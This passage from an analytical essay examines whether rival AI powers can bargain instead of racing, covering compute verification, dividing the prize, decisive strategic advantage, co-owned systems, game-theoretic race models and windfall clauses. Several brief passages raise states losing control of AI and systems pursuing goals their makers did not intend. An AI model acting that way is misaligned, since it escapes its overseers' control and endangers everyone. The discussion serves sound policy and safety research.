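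This reply is most convincing for a ban on constructing new data centres above a certain size. It is weaker where companies already run very large data centres for ordinary customers, because an inspector can't tell from the building alone whether somebody inside is training a forbidden system. The inspector would then need something like the missile sensor, perhaps built into the chips, that measured the size of a training run and revealed nothing else. Even that would not detect a developer whose better algorithms let it train a forbidden system within the permitted size. To rule this out, the inspector would have to examine the algorithms, which are among the secrets a developer has most reason to protect.

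## Whether an AI capability can be shared

An inspector who measures the size of a training run is checking only computing power, which is one part of what AI rivals compete for. They also want the trained model, the use of it, the money it earns, the power to direct it, and the advantage of having it first. The argument that an indivisible prize leaves nothing to agree on treats all of these as one object. Taken separately, most of them are easy to divide:

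| Part of the prize | How A and B could divide it | What stays unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | By the chip or by the hour | Who finishes a frontier training run first |
| Model weights | Each takes a full copy | Nobody can take a copy back |
| Access through an interface | By user, task or quantity | The provider can cut it off |
| Income | By any percentage | Whether the side that collects it keeps paying |
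| Decisions about the system | By subject, by turns or by joint consent | Who decides when the owners disagree |
| Being first | Only one can be first, though the rivals could arrange a tie | Whether the leader would really wait |

### Chips, weights and access

Chips are such small units that almost any split is possible, but the split affects who finishes first. Suppose a frontier training run would take 70,000 chips three months, and A and B divide 100,000 chips between them. If A gets 60,000 and B gets 40,000, A needs 3.5 months and B needs 5.25. If their methods were equally good, an even split would let both finish in 4.2 months.

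Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in files that can be copied, so A and B can each have a full set. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The research organisation Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A copy is less useful to a side without enough chips to run it. Weights are also hard to trade for concessions made over time, because once A has handed them over in return for ten years of concessions, it has nothing left to withhold if B stops making them in the second year.

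Sharing access has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The developer runs the model on its own machines, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. A could give B access one month at a time and stop if B broke their agreement. But B would depend on A, which might also be able to read B's queries, so few governments would plan a military operation this way.

A government that feared losing control of a model could let foreign customers use it through an interface but forbid anyone to host it abroad, since a host might copy the weights. Rivals can therefore bargain over use and possession separately.

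### What resists division

Two owners, A and B, can divide many decisions about a system. A might direct its medical research and B its work on energy, or they might alternate. But no list of subjects will cover every case. Economists call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control". Either one owner has that right or the system needs a rule for breaking ties.

Being first is even harder to divide. The rivals could agree to deploy their systems on the same day. The side that was ready sooner would then have to wait, and its rival would need some assurance that the waiting side was not using its system privately.

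These obstacles rule out a settlement only if being first and having final control make up most of the prize's value, a fraction r. The remaining 1 − r can be divided, so the prize share S can be at most 1 − r. In the worked example, where A has a 60% chance of winning a fight that destroys a fifth of the prize, B will accept second place for any share above 0.32. A can therefore take the lead and still satisfy B as long as r is below 0.68. Even if r were two-thirds, the remaining third would be enough to compensate B.

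In general, A can take the lead peacefully if r is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), the upper end of the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, r can be as high as 0.92. Giving the lead to the weaker side is harder. If B took it in the original example, A would want at least 0.48 in compensation, so r would have to be below 0.52.

All this assumes that A keeps paying after it takes the lead. A decisive strategic advantage would both push r towards 1 and leave B unable to hold A to its promises.

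### The case that being first settles everything

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in Mateusz's essay for the research group Convergence Analysis.

The usual argument begins with a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, a developer can run many copies of them to build better systems, which do the research faster still. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such an "intelligence explosion" could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly. A short lead could then produce a large technological gap. If automation made research ten times faster, a developer seven months ahead would make as much progress as previously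 took almost six years before its rival automated research too.

The leader would still have to turn that progress into military power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of submarines, which help deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster, then before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding it would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service. Rendall and his co-authors report similar worries about mobile missile launchers and a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

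Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack such a project before it succeeds. They also warn that a state might lose control of its own AI. In their view, the divisible parts of the prize would do little to reassure B, because a side that dominated the world could take them back.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

Mateusz distinguishes two claims that advocates of racing often conflate: that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage, and that the United States could build it soon enough, in present conditions, to justify the effort. The first claim does not imply the second, and a government deciding whether to race needs the second.

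He also points out that a much stronger country can still fail to impose its will, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These cases show how hard it is to govern people who resist, but a leader in AI might want something easier, such as disabling a rival's data centres, which could preserve its lead without an occupation.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear rival, partly because the defender could take countermeasures. An attacker would also need a very high success rate against each warhead. Suppose B has 400 warheads and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance that none does is under 2%. At 99.9% per warhead, A still has a one-in-three chance of facing retaliation. A's odds are better if the warheads could all fail together. A cyberattack on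 the system that sends launch orders might disable them all at once, and B might not know until it tried to retaliate.

A country can also be slow to use what it invents. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption by armed forces and other institutions as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Procuring and producing new weapons also takes time, during which spies can steal the designs and rivals can respond. This argument is much more persuasive for submarines and missile defences than for cyberattacks, which don't have to be manufactured.

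The political scientist Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, questions whether there is one race to win. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he describes separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which the United States leads in advanced AI services while China gains ground in spreading cheaper models and applying AI to machines. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including the integration of AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

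A settlement would be much easier if the rivals were competing in several races instead of one. If A led in models and B in robotics, each would have something the other wanted, and neither would have to accept second place in everything. But Kahl's argument depends on the races staying separate. If the best models could soon design better robots, chips and factories than anyone else, winning the first race would make it much easier to win the rest. Kahl describes today's economy well, but the claim that AI could give one side a decisive advantage is about what happens after AI research is automated.

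The case against looks stronger for AI at or somewhat above human level, because nuclear retaliation and slow adoption would still constrain the leader. Nobody has a good way to judge whether this holds for a system far beyond that level, but rivals may act on the possibility anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT and contributed to a strategy of restricting China's supply of chips.

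There is less evidence of a matching belief in Beijing. Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had not stated a clear view and seemed mostly interested in specific applications, and Rendall and his co-authors write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A difference like this could help the two sides settle. If being first is worth 0.7 to A and only 0.3 to B, B might give up its claim in return for a concession that matters little to A. But A's eagerness could also persuade B that it had undervalued the lead, and the opportunity for a deal would disappear.

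### How far ahead the leaders are

In late 2026, the ranking of the leading developers depended on the test. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that combines several measures of ability, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. A month later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and the best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Safety filters lowered the OpenAI and Anthropic scores by refusing some tasks.

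Arena ranks AI models using votes by people comparing anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for the week of 16 to 22 November with 1527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The highest-placed Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. On Arena's scale, that 39-point gap means users would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's answer to Kimi K3's about 56% of the time.

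The gap between China and the United States looks larger on harder tasks. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. Later that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, covered the same model's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 on average. A government worried about sabotage would care far more about the hacking results than about website design.

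Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported a gap of around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the scale. Kimi K3's Arena score is 2.6% below the leader's, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 46 on the Artificial Analysis index is 21% below Claude Opus 5.5's. The index's tests changed in October, which widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12.

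China's disadvantage in computing power is greater. Kahl puts American firms' share of the world's AI computing at roughly 70% and Chinese firms' at about 10%. Chips matter for bargaining because they can turn a small lead in methods into a larger one, and because the United States could offer them in a deal. That offer may lose value over time, since Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

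Gul also writes that three companies dominate frontier AI in the United States, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. A settlement between the two governments would have to bind all of these companies, and an understanding between any two companies would leave the others free to take the lead.

These comparisons cover only released models, so they could miss a large private lead. Among released models, the leader changes from test to test, and a follower is usually months rather than years behind. That gap is reassuring if the value of being first fades as others catch up, but a seven-month lead could be decisive if AI research is about to speed up tenfold.

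### One system with two owners

The rivals could avoid the question of who is first by building a single system together, but they would then have to agree on what it should do. Critch and Russell (2017) studied this problem mathematically in *Servant of Many Masters*, partly because two nations that could not agree on a policy for a joint system might build separate ones and race.

If both owners have the same beliefs about the world, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the answer. The owners fix a weight for each side's interests, and the system maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell proved that this is inefficient when the owners disagree about what will happen. A policy is efficient, in their sense, if no alternative would look better to one owner without looking worse to the other. At every step, an efficient policy chooses the action that maximises

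wA × PA × EA + wB × PB × EB

The starting weights are wA and wB. PA is the probability that A originally gave to everything the system has since observed, and EA is the benefit A would expect from the action under its own beliefs. PB and EB are defined the same way for B. The owner whose predictions are more accurate has the higher P, so the system gives that owner's interests more weight over time.

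Suppose A and B own a system for a year. They can use it for A's projects alone, for B's alone, or half for each. Each owner values sole use at 30, half use at 20 and no use at 0. A is 90% sure that a new training method will work, and B is 90% sure that it will fail. If they share the system evenly, each gets 20. If they agree that A will have it when the method works and B will have it when the method fails, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. (Critch and Russell use the same payoffs for two people who disagree about the colour of a cake.)

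With equal starting weights, success would raise A's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Giving A sole use would then be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 on the weighted scale, and sharing would be worth 20. The system switches from sharing to sole use once one owner's weight passes two-thirds. If A had put the chance of success at 60% and B at 40%, one correct prediction would raise A's weight to 0.6, and the two owners would continue to share. A second correct prediction at the same odds would raise it to 0.69, and A would get sole use.

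The contract is a bet, and both owners like it because each expects to win. An outsider who thought the method had an even chance of working would expect each owner to get only 15, less than the 20 from sharing. So the contract may be a bad idea even though it is efficient given the owners' own beliefs. It also requires each owner to know what the other believes, and rivals have reasons to misstate their beliefs to get better odds.

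Critch and Russell acknowledge that the approach works only if the owners are willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. The loser of a bet is in the same position as the loser of a costless lottery. Suppose either owner would have a 50% chance of winning a fight for the system, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. The loser would get nothing by complying but could expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12 from fighting.

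A smaller bet avoids this. The owners could share the system evenly on 60% of days and give the winner sole use on the other 40%. The loser would then get 12, just enough to make fighting pointless, and the winner would get 24. Beforehand, each would expect 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 12 = 22.8. That is less than 27 but better than 20, and the contract needs no enforcer. It would need one if sole use made the winner stronger, because the loser would do better to fight before the winner's extra days began. The problem would disappear if the system itself could enforce the contract and neither owner could tamper with that enforcement.

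### Joint projects and shared vetoes

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. There would then be no race to win, because there would be only one developer. The moratorium is the weak point, because China alone has dozens of capable developers and members would have many places to look for a forbidden project.

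A joint project also needs a location. If all the machines were in A's territory, A could seize them just as the system became valuable. The owners could instead put half the chips in each country and keep a copy of the weights at both sites. A breakup would then leave both with a working model and the same computing power, so neither would gain much by causing one. But both would also keep what they had learned from each other, and the race would resume from a more advanced point.

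The United States proposed international control of atomic energy, an earlier decisive technology, in the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. Each government objected to the stage that required it to rely on the other. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over timing if one side already had a better system to contribute.

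A shared veto requires less of the owners, since each only needs to be able to stop the system. Britain and the United States had such a veto over the American Thor missiles that Britain hosted around 1960, which could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. The owners of an AI system could encrypt its weights and each hold half of the decryption key. But the computer would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the computer at that moment might be able to copy them.

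A veto also does not help the owners choose between two uses they both consider acceptable. If the system stands idle until they agree, the owner who loses less from the delay has the advantage. Suppose A loses 3 units of value for each idle month and B loses 1. B can hold out longer for the tasks it prefers, even though the two vetoes are formally equal. The owners could limit this advantage by agreeing in advance on what the system will do during a deadlock, but they would then have to bargain over that default, and each would want one that favoured itself.

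## Whether sharing the gains would stop a race to deploy

Rivals who cannot agree on how to run one system together might still agree that whoever deploys first will share the proceeds. Each would then have less to gain from deploying first, and both might spend more time making their systems safe. How much they would have to share depends on what each expects the other to do before either deploys.

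### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, models two rivals who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human cognitive task. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces gains worth V, of which the follower gets the share S and the leader keeps the rest. If the system is unsafe, a global catastrophe costs each side D. Their expected payoffs are:

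Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5, D = 10 and the follower gets none of the gains. If the prize is worth 6, the leader expects 3 from the gains, loses 5 to the risk of catastrophe and pays 1 to deploy, for a total of −3. Deploying therefore has a negative expected payoff, but it is still better than following, which has an expected payoff of −5.

The risk of catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 5 whoever deploys, so it drops out when a rival compares leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Leading is better when (1 − 2S)πV is more than I, so a rival deploys once the prize V is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 2 in the example.

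The leader benefits from deploying only once V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 12. The threshold for the two sides together is higher, at (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, or 22, because a catastrophe would hit both. Between 2 and 12, the leader deploys despite expecting a loss, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the two higher thresholds would rise to 102 and 202, but a rival would still deploy at 2, so the greater danger would widen the region without deterring anyone.

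The race also leaves the rivals less time to work on safety. In the model, π rises towards 1 ever more slowly, so it takes about 3.3 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 50%. For a prize of 6, waiting for 90% instead of deploying at 50% would turn a joint loss of 8 into a joint gain of 2.4. But a rival that waited alone would expect the other to deploy first.

### How large a share would be enough

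To close the gap, the follower's share has to be large enough that leading becomes attractive only when deployment is good for both sides together. Setting the two thresholds equal gives

I/((1 − 2S)π) = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

and solving for S gives

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, S* is 5/11, or about 45%. If the prize is worth 22, the expected gains are 11. The leader gets 6, which exactly covers its expected loss of 5 and its cost of 1, and the follower gets 5, which covers its own expected loss. If the prize is worth any less, following is better than leading, so neither side has a reason to rush.

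The leader's extra share only has to cover the cost of deploying. That cost matters less as the catastrophe gets worse, so S* approaches 50%. S* is 25% when D is 1, 45% when D is 10 and 49.5% when D is 100.

A smaller share does much less than its size suggests:

| Follower's share | Prize at which leading beats following | Prize at which deploying pays for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
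| 0.2 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 5/11 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.48 | 50 | 23.1 |

Giving the follower 40% still leaves a wide range of prizes for which the leader would deploy at an expected loss. At 48%, each side would wait for the other even when both would gain from deployment. Tan prefers to err toward delay, since it only postpones the benefits, while deploying too early could be ruinous.

The required share also depends on how much of I the rivals have yet to spend. Developers pay for training before they decide whether to deploy. If only a tenth of the cost remained by then, a rival would deploy for a prize of just 0.2. S* would rise to 49.5%, so only a nearly equal split would prevent a race.

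The rivals may not be able to split the prize equally, because they cannot share r, the part of its value that comes from being first and having final control. In the example, they can close the gap only if r is below about 55%, and this limit falls to 50% when D is very large.

### When each side thinks it is the safer one

Sharing works less well if the rivals distrust each other's safety work. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. Each then expects a loss of 6 from following and 5 from leading. That difference is enough to cover the cost of deploying, so each side would rather lead than follow, however small the prize. The expected loss from a catastrophe now depends on who leads, so a larger D makes each side more eager to go first.

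Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and thinks that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' efforts with it. Even an equal split would not remove it, because each side thinks its rival's system is less likely to work safely and so would expect gains of 0.25V from leading but only 0.2V from following. Besides splitting the gains, the rivals would have to agree on safety tests or share their safety methods.

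Instead of rewarding the follower, a regulator could penalise the leader. Tan suggests requiring a large deposit before deployment, which a developer would forfeit for releasing a system without independent safety certification. In his formula, however, the leader loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe. On that basis, the deposit must be 2D, or 20 in the example, to raise the deployment threshold from 2 to 22. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. If the follower also gets a quarter of the gains, a deposit of 9 is enough. Rival states have no shared regulator to collect it, although rival companies may.

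### What if neither side deploys?

The cancellation effect comes from comparing leading with following. If neither side deploys, there is no catastrophe and no prize, so both get 0. When the prize is 6, that is better than leading (−3) or following (−5).

To include this possibility, suppose each side chooses whether to try to deploy, and each has an equal chance of leading if both try. A's payoffs are then:

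| | B waits | B tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −5 |
| A tries to deploy | −3 | −4 |

A should wait if B will wait and deploy if B will deploy. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Both sides prefer mutual restraint and neither would gain by breaking it, but each will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. With these numbers, the value of the prize determines which situation the rivals are in:

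| Value of the prize | A's best choice if B waits | A's best choice if B tries to deploy | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Wait | Wait | No race |
| 2 to 12 | Wait | Deploy | Trust dilemma |
| 12 to 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Both gain on average from racing |

The suicide region is therefore the same range of prizes as the trust dilemma. Within it, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that each side thinks the other might hold back. For a prize of 6, A should race only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to race. If D were 100 instead of 10, that figure would be 98%.

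Modest sharing also looks more useful from this point of view. Giving the follower 20% raises Tan's deployment threshold only from 2 to 3.3, but it raises the 75% to 90%, so A would hold back even if it were fairly pessimistic about B.

Tan is aware of the issue and says that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. A side that waits will then suffer either its rival's domination or a catastrophe. If A is certain that B will deploy, his conclusion follows. He contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. If a side that waits could expect to survive in the example, that change alone would raise the threshold from 2 to 12 and make it depend on D again.

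### Models in which restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AGI. One of them is certain to build it, so they are deciding only how to build it. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which represents risks such as losing control of the system.

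Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating alone then gains it 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost c is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 16, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other is careful. Sharing the prize makes restraint easier here too. If coming first were worth 70 and coming second 50, a country would gain only 4 by accelerating alone, so any shared cost above 4 would deter it.

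Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large c is. A country whose rival has accelerated bears the shared cost anyway, so it may as well accelerate too. The cancellation effect applies here again, but only after one side has started to race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. If c = 10, accelerating alone still brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. Assume that each country has to choose one pace and keep to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but that threat is weaker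 when few rounds are left.

Another RAND author, Root (2026), begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a game that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Repeated play can support restraint in the earlier RAND report but adds to instability in Root's analysis, so it is not a dependable remedy.

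Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma from the start. Besides loss of control, they count the risk of war and the danger that whoever controls the system would overthrow democracy at home. Their illustrative payoffs give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their table prints these last two numbers the other way round, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.)

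With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough. But the figure is low because they assume a side gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8, each side would need to think its rival was more than 33% likely to hold back.

They also give an example in which the United States races. It is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will accept a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of Chinese dominance. It would hold back if it could bring its estimate of China's chance below 10%, even if the rivalry and the technology stayed the same.

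A 2026 online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how dangerous the technology has to be for this reasoning to apply. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, which is a disaster for everyone. The race is a trust dilemma if the chance of losing control is more than W/(W + H), where W is the value of winning and H is the harm from losing control. This threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

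Apart from the cost of deploying, this dividing line is the same as the threshold of 12 in Tan's model, where deploying alone starts to be better than nothing happening. The essay's author concludes that rivals below that line could keep an agreement, but Tan concludes that they will race to disaster.

As the essay notes, the dividing line does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But when defeat would be worse, each side needs more trust that the other will hold back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a side should race when it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to race. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold drops to 29%.

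A reader's comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* questions the assumption that disaster outweighs victory. The winner might control vast resources far into the future, and a leader might hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma as long as the chance of losing control was below 50%.

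### How a rival responds to restraint

These models differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens if one side holds back. If its rival would deploy anyway, holding back wouldn't prevent the shared catastrophe, so only the prize affects the decision. The catastrophe becomes a reason for restraint if the rival might also hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They add that a government's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race. China's apparent lack of determination to race gives their view some support.

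However, one company's restraint can lead its rivals to speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies choosing how fast to go. In the model, when one of three evenly matched companies slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is more than three times the stake, and speed up if it is less. With two companies, the formula implies that the rival always slows down. But a voluntary pledge to adopt a common slower pace would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

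Unequal rivals may also respond differently. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare a moratorium on superintelligence with a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some conditions, the leading country prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The country behind then races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake, so the leader's restraint would fail even though it was sincere.

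Sharing the gains would help with this problem, since the country that is behind most needs a reason not to race. Roussel and colleagues find that the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to become stable. They also find that a pause is easier when countries are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, and hardest when the two countries are almost level and confident that someone can.

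With monitoring, each side could see whether the other was holding back. Tan expects this to help while both rivals are far from AGI, because a leader that knew its rival could not deploy soon would not need to hurry. Near the end of the race, monitoring could backfire, because a rival that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize, so that the side behind has less to fear from losing.

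### What a windfall clause could transfer

The best-known proposal for such a promise is the windfall clause, under which AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In the version by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, the obligation works like an income tax and depends on the size of the world economy:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Portion of profits in this band that the company gives away |
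|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profits. A promise made decades earlier would be much cheaper, because the company would probably never have to pay. For a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits every year from 2060, they put the expected cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. Companies may therefore be more willing to sign before anyone knows who will win.

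These payments would be far too small to stop the race in Tan's model. They would also narrow the gap between leading and following less than payments to the losing rival would, because the clause benefits humanity in general. A payment to the rival narrows the gap by twice the amount paid, since the winner loses that amount and the rival gains it. A donation that both rivals value equally narrows the gap only by the amount donated. To raise the threshold from 2 to 22, the winner would have to donate 10/11 of the prize or pay the rival 5/11. Under the proposed schedule, a company whose profits equalled the entire world product would give away only 47% of them, which would raise the threshold to 3.8.

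This is not a fair test of the original proposal, which O'Keefe and colleagues designed to reduce inequality and support people who lose their jobs to automation. Tan has in mind a treaty that would pay the second mover directly.

A smaller pledge can do more if developers choose how much safety to sacrifice. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a windfall clause to the kind of race model that Emery-Xu and colleagues later extended. In the earlier case, the race is fully decisive and enmity (how much a developer minds losing) is 0.9. Without a clause, a leader with an advantage of 0.45 builds a system that has a 50% chance of being safe.

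If both companies pledge half the prize to causes they value 80% as much as keeping the money, the winner keeps 0.5 and values the donation at 0.4. The loser also benefits from the donation, so losing is less bad and effective enmity falls to 0.5. The chance of a safe system rises to 0.45/0.5, or 90%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 even though it gives away half its winnings, and the loser's rises from 0.05 to about 0.41.

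The results are better than in Tan's model because each reduction in rivalry immediately makes the winner's system safer. But the gain depends on the companies caring a lot about the causes they fund, and a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway would gain nothing by joining.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company has to give up its winnings alone. They also find that companies would usually still want the clause after learning who was ahead, which they take as evidence that an early pledge is credible. But this finding covers only the period before anyone has won. Once a company has the profits and the danger has passed, it would gain by keeping the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

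The share S in Tan's model depends on the same kind of promise. If both rivals thought the winner had only a 50% chance of paying, a promised share of 5/11 would be worth 5/22, and the prize at which they would race to deploy would fall from 22 to 3.7. To make the promise worth 5/11 again, the winner would have to offer 10/11 of the prize, which would give it even more reason not to pay.

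## Whether the side that gets ahead can bind itself

A winner powerful enough to keep all the gains might also be powerful enough to conquer the loser. If A seems likely to win, B may therefore attack first. A would suffer in that war too, so A would benefit from a promise B could believe.

Patell and Guest study how the United States could make such a promise. Under the policy they call "restraint", it would not threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make this easy. The purpose is to spare the United States a war, so they don't regard restraint as a favour to adversaries. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

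### Why an ordinary promise is not enough

Governments can make a promise more believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it, but a decisive advantage could make the penalty trivial. Suppose a government agrees to forfeit 10% of its country's current yearly income if it breaks a promise. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger, the penalty falls to 1% of yearly income, while the gains from dominating a rival may be enormous. A government's past good behaviour is also weak evidence that it will keep its promise, because other countries could punish bad behaviour then and might not be able to later.

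A government's aims may change as well. New leaders take office, and leaders who never wanted to dominate anyone may change their minds once they are able to. No official has held so much power before, so adversaries may assume the worst about how it would be used.

### Which costs make a promise credible

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper model this problem. To put numbers on their model, suppose each side would lose 2 in a war now. If B doesn't attack, A gains a decisive advantage and then either dominates B or holds back. If A dominates, B loses 10. An aggressive A gains 6 from this, while a restrained A gains nothing, and only A knows which type it is. If A holds back, both sides get 0. Without a commitment from A, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to be aggressive, since a 20% chance of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 2 from war.

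Spending money at the start can make a threat credible, but it can't show B that A will be restrained. A state that mobilises its troops shows that it cares enough about a dispute to pay for the mobilisation. But an aggressive A would match anything a restrained A is willing to spend, so B learns nothing from the spending. A restrained A would pay up to 2 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 8 because it would also gain 6 from dominance.

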